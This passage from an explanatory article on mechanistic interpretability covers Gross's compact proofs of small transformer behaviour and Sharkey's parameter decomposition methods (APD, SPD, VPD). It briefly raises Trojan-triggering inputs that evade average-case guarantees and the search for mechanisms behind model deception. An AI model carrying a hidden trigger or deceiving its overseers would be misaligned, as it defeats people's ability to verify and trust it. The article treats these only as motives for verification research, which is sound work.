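He said that knowing the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token is enough to avoid this exponential growth. Everything else can be treated as error. The head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to, so a mixture of different distractors is never worse than the worst of them alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in the last position (where the network gives its answer), and one distractor. That leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations, each of which must be checked with different numbers of copies of the distractor. The proof also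 saves work by computing the separate parts of the network once and reusing the results.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building a proof. These are the average results for four of them:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic (three different numbers) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with one insight left out | 2 million | 34.9% |

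The last row leaves out the insight that some quantities in the network barely vary from case to case. Using this insight doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation, which is the kind of difference the test should detect. The guarantees also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely.

Filan worried that average accuracy is the wrong measure if the danger is a rare disaster. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 of the possible inputs unaccounted for, and these could easily include inputs that trigger a Trojan. Gross answered that these proofs divide the inputs into cases, so one can give the dangerous cases more weight or try to show that there are none. But the bounds might then be much worse.

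### Small errors that nobody can explain

The sub-cubic proofs give weaker guarantees largely because of what Gross calls structureless noise. In the max-of-k networks, the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's size is about 620 times as strong as the next largest part. The rest looks random and has almost no effect, but a proof has to establish that the effect is so small.

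A hundred errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if the signs all agree. Someone who can't explain why the errors cancel has to assume the total is 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention calculation and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the estimated error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the bound useless.

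Filan asked what was wrong with multiplying the matrices out and looking at the result. Gross admitted this isn't so bad, even in large networks. But once there are non-linear functions between the matrices, one has to consider all the ways they might interact. Filan concluded that this is basically the same as running the network on every input.

Filan then suggested checking a random sample of entries in the final matrix. If all of them are small, the rest probably are too. Gross thought this was a great approach and was looking for someone to work on it with him. He had started with full proofs because their theory is more solid and they don't require assumptions about which errors are independent. For some purposes, showing that something is probably true isn't enough. Gross gave the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". A proof of this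 would also show that attackers can't run arbitrary code on the machine, because such code could print something. Evidence that unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't rule out such an attack.

### From symmetry to language

The test has already helped researchers choose between explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* and a later paper proposed different algorithms for the same networks, which combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed. Networks that combine permutations of five objects can learn a set of five evenly spaced vectors, which each permutation rearranges just as it rearranges the objects. As a result, the score of a candidate answer depends almost entirely on how it differs from the correct one, and a single argument can cover many pairs of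 inputs.

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. Their own explanation led to a proof that runs three times faster than brute force and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. For the other networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may just be too loose, and a weak bound isn't enough to tell which.

A loose bound can still point to something worth investigating. Chun Hei Yip, Gross and others studied how neurons combine the rotations in modular addition. They found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up boxes, one per neuron. The bounds were loose because the team didn't understand why the errors from boxes that are too big and too small cancel out so well. Gross said that whenever he got stuck trying to shorten a proof, he found something he had wrongly thought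 he understood.

Filan asked what tasks like group multiplication, which didn't worry him in themselves, could teach anyone about language. Gross said that the tedious techniques for bounding errors had carried over unchanged from max-of-k to the other two tasks. Networks that do group multiplication are unsurprisingly symmetrical, since group theory is the study of symmetry, but Gross also used the word more broadly, to mean that a network ignores some differences and treats the remaining cases alike. It might do this with synonyms, or with a word and its capitalised form. This is plausible, since a network that treated every input as a special case couldn't generalise. Still, Gross expected most existing explanations of language models, beyond simple ones like these, to give useless bounds.

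Gross hoped to make progress with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all the layers at once. He planned to treat its reconstruction as if it were the network and then bound the difference between the two. If features acted independently, he could check each feature once instead of every piece of text. Because they don't, he also planned to measure how much each pair interferes. When Filan asked why he would stop at pairs, Gross called them a sensible default and said he could move on to groups of three wherever the errors were large.

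The project was about four weeks old at the time. Gross expected the bounds themselves to be useless for almost any practical number of features, but hoped the measurements would show which interactions were missing from the explanation. During the interview, he and Filan tried to work out whether the method would need less computation than brute force, but gave up.

### How far could proofs go?

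Gross didn't expect anyone to get compact proofs about models like GPT-4 as they are. He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change a model to fit what people understand about it, for example by training it to suppress the noise, though it would still be very difficult.

Filan also wondered what to prove, since a dangerous output may look good. Gross suggested proving something weak, such as that a second model judges the outputs safe. If the proof were short enough, people could read it to find out why the outputs look safe, and whether it's because they are safe. Filan replied that a short proof about a large model would be so powerful that he was becoming more pessimistic about getting one. Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

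When critical settings need guarantees, Gross would rather have an AI write ordinary software and then prove things about that software. Filan wasn't sure this would always be possible. He pointed out that airliners still have human pilots, probably because it's hard to write a program that does the whole job as well.

Asked to grade the field, Gross said that by the standard of compact proofs "the mech interp that everyone's doing is horrible". He added that most researchers aren't trying to guarantee anything, and that the search for meaningful structure in networks was going decently. He said that researchers who wanted to do well by his standard should try to explain the whole network on the whole dataset. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers only one layer and doesn't show how its features lead to those in the next. Gross thought crosscoders came closest to what he wanted, with the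 possible exception of attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Sharkey discussed with Filan a few months later.

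## What counts as a part of a network?

Sharkey is best known for early work on sparse autoencoders, and his dissatisfaction with them led to attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). A sparse autoencoder breaks up a network's activations, which are the results of its computations, but Sharkey wanted to break up the parameters, which do the computing. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan said the new method looked like "almost just a sparse autoencoder for the network". Sharkey agreed that both methods are meant to describe a network with as few objects as possible, but thought APD's objects were better.

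Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced APD in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, where they list several complaints about sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders reconstruct activations with significant errors. They are also prone to feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so the number of parts depends on the autoencoder size a researcher chose. And they don't explain why related features point in similar directions. Sharkey's example was that the features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen probably lie close together because the network later does some "German computation" to all of them. If so, that computation is a better unit than the three features. He admitted that the computations might also have an unexplained geometry.

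Filan didn't bring up his own remark to Gross, three months earlier, that it was mysterious that sparse autoencoders work at all.

### Splitting the parameters

A network's parameters form one long list of numbers, θ*. APD looks for C parameter components, P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length as θ*. The components should be faithful, meaning they add up to θ*, and minimal, meaning only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each should also be simple, because otherwise θ* itself could serve as the only component.

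APD measures simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output, and higher-rank matrices handle more directions. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values, λ, that aren't zero. These values measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Rank changes in whole steps, which makes it hard to reduce by gradual training, so APD penalises the singular values instead.

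Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L_faithfulness = Σ (θ* − (P₁ + … + P_C))², summed over all parameters

L_minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ))

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ, summed over the matrices in the active components

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

Here f(x, θ*) is the network's output on input x, κ is the sum of the components selected for that input, and D measures how far apart the two outputs are. The power p is at most 1, and α and β set the weights.

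To select the components, APD runs the network forwards on an input and works backwards to get gradients, which measure how much each output would change if each parameter changed slightly. For each component, it multiplies these gradients by the component's values and adds up the results to estimate roughly how much each output would change if the component were removed. The root mean square of these estimates over all outputs is the component's attribution. APD keeps the k components with the largest attributions, runs the network forwards again with only those, and updates them to bring the second output closer to the original. In practice k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

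### Toy networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues tried the method on small networks where they thought they knew the right answer. The first was a toy model of superposition, which squeezes five inputs into two dimensions and then tries to recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W is an arrow in the two-dimensional space, and the five arrows tend to point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each arrow has length 1.2 and b is −0.44 for every output. If the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the first output is 1.44 − 0.44 = 1. The two neighbouring outputs receive interference of about 0.44, which b cancels. The other two receive negative numbers, which ReLU turns into zero.

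Only the first column of W mattered for that input, and the other four could have been zero. The columns are therefore natural candidates for the network's mechanisms. (Sharkey called them rows in the interview, where he described the matrix the other way round.)

APD recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.998 for five inputs in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 inputs in ten. But the recovered columns were only 89% and 94% of the right length. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty, which favours small values, conflicted with the need to reproduce the output.

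The second network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Training spread each function over several shared neurons, which worked better than using one neuron for each of 50 functions and leaving out the rest. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some falling out of use in training, and learned one for each of the 100 functions. When the team removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed if the components for the active inputs stayed in, but the error increased greatly if they didn't. However, some components had also learned part of a second function. When the team split the neurons into two layers of 25, APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

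The team called this task compressed computation because they weren't sure it was the same as computation in superposition, where a network can compute more functions than it has neurons because it rarely has to compute many at once. In 2025, Jai Bhagat and others, including the APD co-author Stefan Heimersheim, published a post titled *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. The experiment still shows that APD can separate functions that share neurons, but it is weaker evidence that APD would work on networks that do compute in superposition.

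The results also depended heavily on k. On average, one of the 100 inputs was active at a time. With k set to 1, more components took on two whole functions, but with k at 1.28, some functions were split between components. Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for the value that gave the right answer, which requires knowing the answer. APD is based on the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest full description of something, and Filan wondered why that principle couldn't be used to choose k. Sharkey replied that researchers first have to decide how accurate and how simple the description should be, so he expected a range of good trade-offs and no single best one.

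### Why count the parts used on each input?

Filan was puzzled that APD minimises the number of components active on each input rather than the total number used across inputs. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Three are active each time, but six are used in all. Sharkey said he really wanted to minimise the total, and that training on many inputs at once would favour sharing components between them. Filan didn't see how, since each update would improve 1, 3 and 5 for the first input and 2, 4 and 6 for the second. He then suggested that if both inputs rely on the same machinery in the original network, training should pull both sets of components towards that machinery until they merge. Sharkey thought this was roughly right.

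Another reason, according to Braun and colleagues, is that the components have to add up to the original parameters, so APD can't keep adding narrower versions of a component the way a sparse autoencoder can with features.

Filan later asked whether one component per layer would meet APD's criteria for a three-layer network. Sharkey said that it would if every neuron were active on every input. But suppose half of the inputs use one half of the neurons in each layer, and the rest use the other half. Six smaller components, two per layer, then describe the network better, because each input uses only three of them. Minimising the total number of components, rather than the number used per input, would favour the three large ones and hide this division.

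Filan noticed that his explanation of merging assumes there is a true decomposition for training to find. He asked whether APD might only be finding the nicest way to divide up a network. Sharkey was undecided. Even if someone designs a network with certain parts in mind, he said, other descriptions may be equally accurate, and the designer's is better only because it is shorter or simpler. Later he said that researchers "just have to be opinionated" about what makes a good explanation. That seems fair, but it means a successful decomposition doesn't prove the network has those parts in any deeper sense.

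### Taking apart a car

To test his intuitions, Filan imagined applying APD to a car and asked whether it would merge the steering wheel and the speedometer. Both are in use whenever the car is moving. Describing them together is no more complicated than describing them separately, and it leaves one component instead of two.

Sharkey said it depends on what the car is supposed to do. If the aim is to get someone from A to B and the driver doesn't care about speed, removing the speedometer changes little. Filan suggested that a mechanic could also test each part on its own. He concluded that APD needs a wide enough range of inputs to show that two parts are distinct, and Sharkey agreed.

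The appendix to Braun and colleagues gives a more definite answer. In an idealised version of APD, the cost of describing what happens on one input is

L_MDL = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank), summed over the active components

The first term is the number of bits needed to say which of the C components is active, and α is the number of bits needed to record how much each of its ranks matters. In an example with 128 components, log₂ C is 7, and we can set α to 7 as well. If the steering wheel and the speedometer are rank-one components that are always active, describing them separately takes 2 × (7 + 7) = 28 bits, while describing them as a single component takes only 7 + 14 = 21. APD should therefore merge them. But if the speedometer matters only a quarter of the time, describing them separately takes 14 + 3.5 = 17.5 bits on average, so APD should keep them separate. Even then, the answer depends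 on α, which sets how finely to divide the network.

Filan also asked whether APD would count the car's brakes as always active. A driver who isn't braking doesn't need them, but gradients measure the effect of small changes, and pressing the pedal slightly would slow the car down. Sharkey thought this might be stretching the analogy. He wanted to know whether the car would behave differently without its brakes, and gradients only approximate that. He admitted that gradients can also underestimate a part's effect. When an attention head puts nearly all of its attention on one token, a small change to the parameters may have almost no effect, even though removing them would have a large one.

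### Representations or computations?

Filan's most serious worry about the experiments was that they felt "too representation-y". In both toy networks, each input has its own component, so finding the components is much like finding out how the network represents its inputs. But a network may also have mechanisms that don't represent anything in particular, or may need several mechanisms to represent one thing.

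Sharkey shared this worry. He said it had been hard to train networks that have several computational steps and still be sure of the right answer. The team had designed one by hand, in which switches turn four wave-like functions on and off, but APD was very hard to train on it and the best result was imperfect. He suggested a cleaner test, which adds a matrix to the middle of the toy model of superposition that either rotates the compressed data or leaves it unchanged. Every input passes through the whole matrix, so APD should treat it as one more component. Sharkey couldn't remember whether the team had got this to work.

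Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, ran the test by inserting a matrix that leaves the data unchanged. APD failed, but their new method, SPD, passed. In a network with five inputs and two dimensions, SPD had 20 pieces available for each matrix. It used five for the columns of W and two for the inserted matrix, which has rank two.

SPD splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can group into full components later. It uses small trained networks instead of gradients to predict each subcomponent's causal importance for the current input, a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains the output to stay the same. If g is 0, the subcomponent may shrink by any amount or vanish, and if g is 1, it must stay as it is. A penalty keeps g as low as possible. SPD deals with the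 brakes more directly because it tests what happens when a part is weakened or missing.

SPD also has no k to choose. The weight of the penalty on g still matters, but its exact value matters much less than k's did. SPD also updates nearly every subcomponent on every input, which is close to something Filan had suggested. He was surprised that APD trained only the components it had selected, and asked why it didn't also train the others to matter less.

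The new method also changed the team's account of compressed computation. APD had divided the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known beforehand which answer to expect. They now think SPD is right and that a badly chosen k made APD produce a tidy but wrong decomposition, even in their own toy network.

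### Circuits that people already understand

Filan asked whether APD could recover mechanisms that researchers had already worked out, such as induction heads or the algorithms for group multiplication. Sharkey thought it should be possible for induction heads in a toy model. He had developed APD partly because he was dissatisfied with existing ways of decomposing attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since used a successor of APD to identify induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

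Sharkey was less hopeful about using APD on group multiplication and modular addition. If such a network uses all of its mechanisms on every input, APD will return the original network. Sharkey called this "a bullet I'm willing to bite", but it is a significant limitation. Nanda explains modular addition in terms of five key frequencies, a division people find helpful, but the network adds up the scores from all five on every input, so APD would probably have little reason to separate them.

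The neurons in Nanda's network do cluster by frequency, so a method that groups neurons might work better there. Filan's own clustering method looks for groups like this, but it puts each neuron in exactly one group, so it can't separate the 100 functions that share 50 neurons in compressed computation. APD's parameter components are directions in parameter space, so each can use a little of many neurons' weights, in several layers, and leave the rest to other components. Filan's method finds clusters from the weights alone, whereas APD looks for parts that the network can do without on some inputs, so its results depend on which inputs it is given.

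Filan didn't mention his modularity research to Sharkey, but it may have influenced one of his first questions, which was whether it was strange for a mechanism to be, say, three times one parameter minus two times another, rather than a subset of the parameters. Sharkey answered that researchers shouldn't assume in advance that neurons are the right units, and that if a network does favour them, APD should reveal this. Filan's worry about representations also fits the view in his dissertation that a network is more like a program than a stack of recognisable features. Both connections are inferences. The later SPD paper thanks Filan for feedback on a draft.

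### Reaching a language model

APD needed too much memory and computation for large networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the original network, and each training step runs the network forwards and backwards twice. Rank-one subcomponents need much less memory. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size takes only 2,000 numbers to store. Sharkey hoped a method would be ready for larger models in somewhere between three months and three years.

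Less than a year later, in April 2026, a team led by researchers at Goodfire, where Sharkey now works, decomposed a small language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, extends SPD by also searching for the most damaging ways to remove supposedly unnecessary subcomponents and training the decomposition to withstand them. It found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token.

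The table compares the original model with several versions rebuilt from the subcomponents. For each rebuilt version, the last column gives the share of training computation the original model had used when it was about as good as that version.

| Version | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
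| Unnecessary ones removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents marked as necessary therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for damaging removals. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but accept that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search.

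Other results are more encouraging, and one is relevant to Filan's question about the total number of parts. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. This is good evidence that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

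Many of the subcomponents are also easy to interpret. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". More surprisingly, the subcomponents usually span several attention heads. Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token, which is the first step in the usual account of induction. This model has one too, but the team traced the behaviour to a pair of subcomponents spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Researchers who treat each head as a unit would have divided this mechanism incorrectly.

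The team also edited some parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, as a proof of concept. VPD still has five losses to balance, and its developers aren't confident that they have chosen the best ones. They provide a recipe for tuning them, so VPD still depends on hyperparameters, but less severely than APD did.

Filan asked Sharkey what this research could do for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. These models write out intermediate steps and read them back, so the mechanisms that matter may be spread over many runs of the network. Sharkey still thought it was worth understanding single runs. People want to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, and he didn't see how they could measure this without looking inside the model. He doubted that humans would ever understand everything in such a model, but hoped that a reliable set of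 parts would give them a starting point when looking for specific mechanisms, such as those behind deception.
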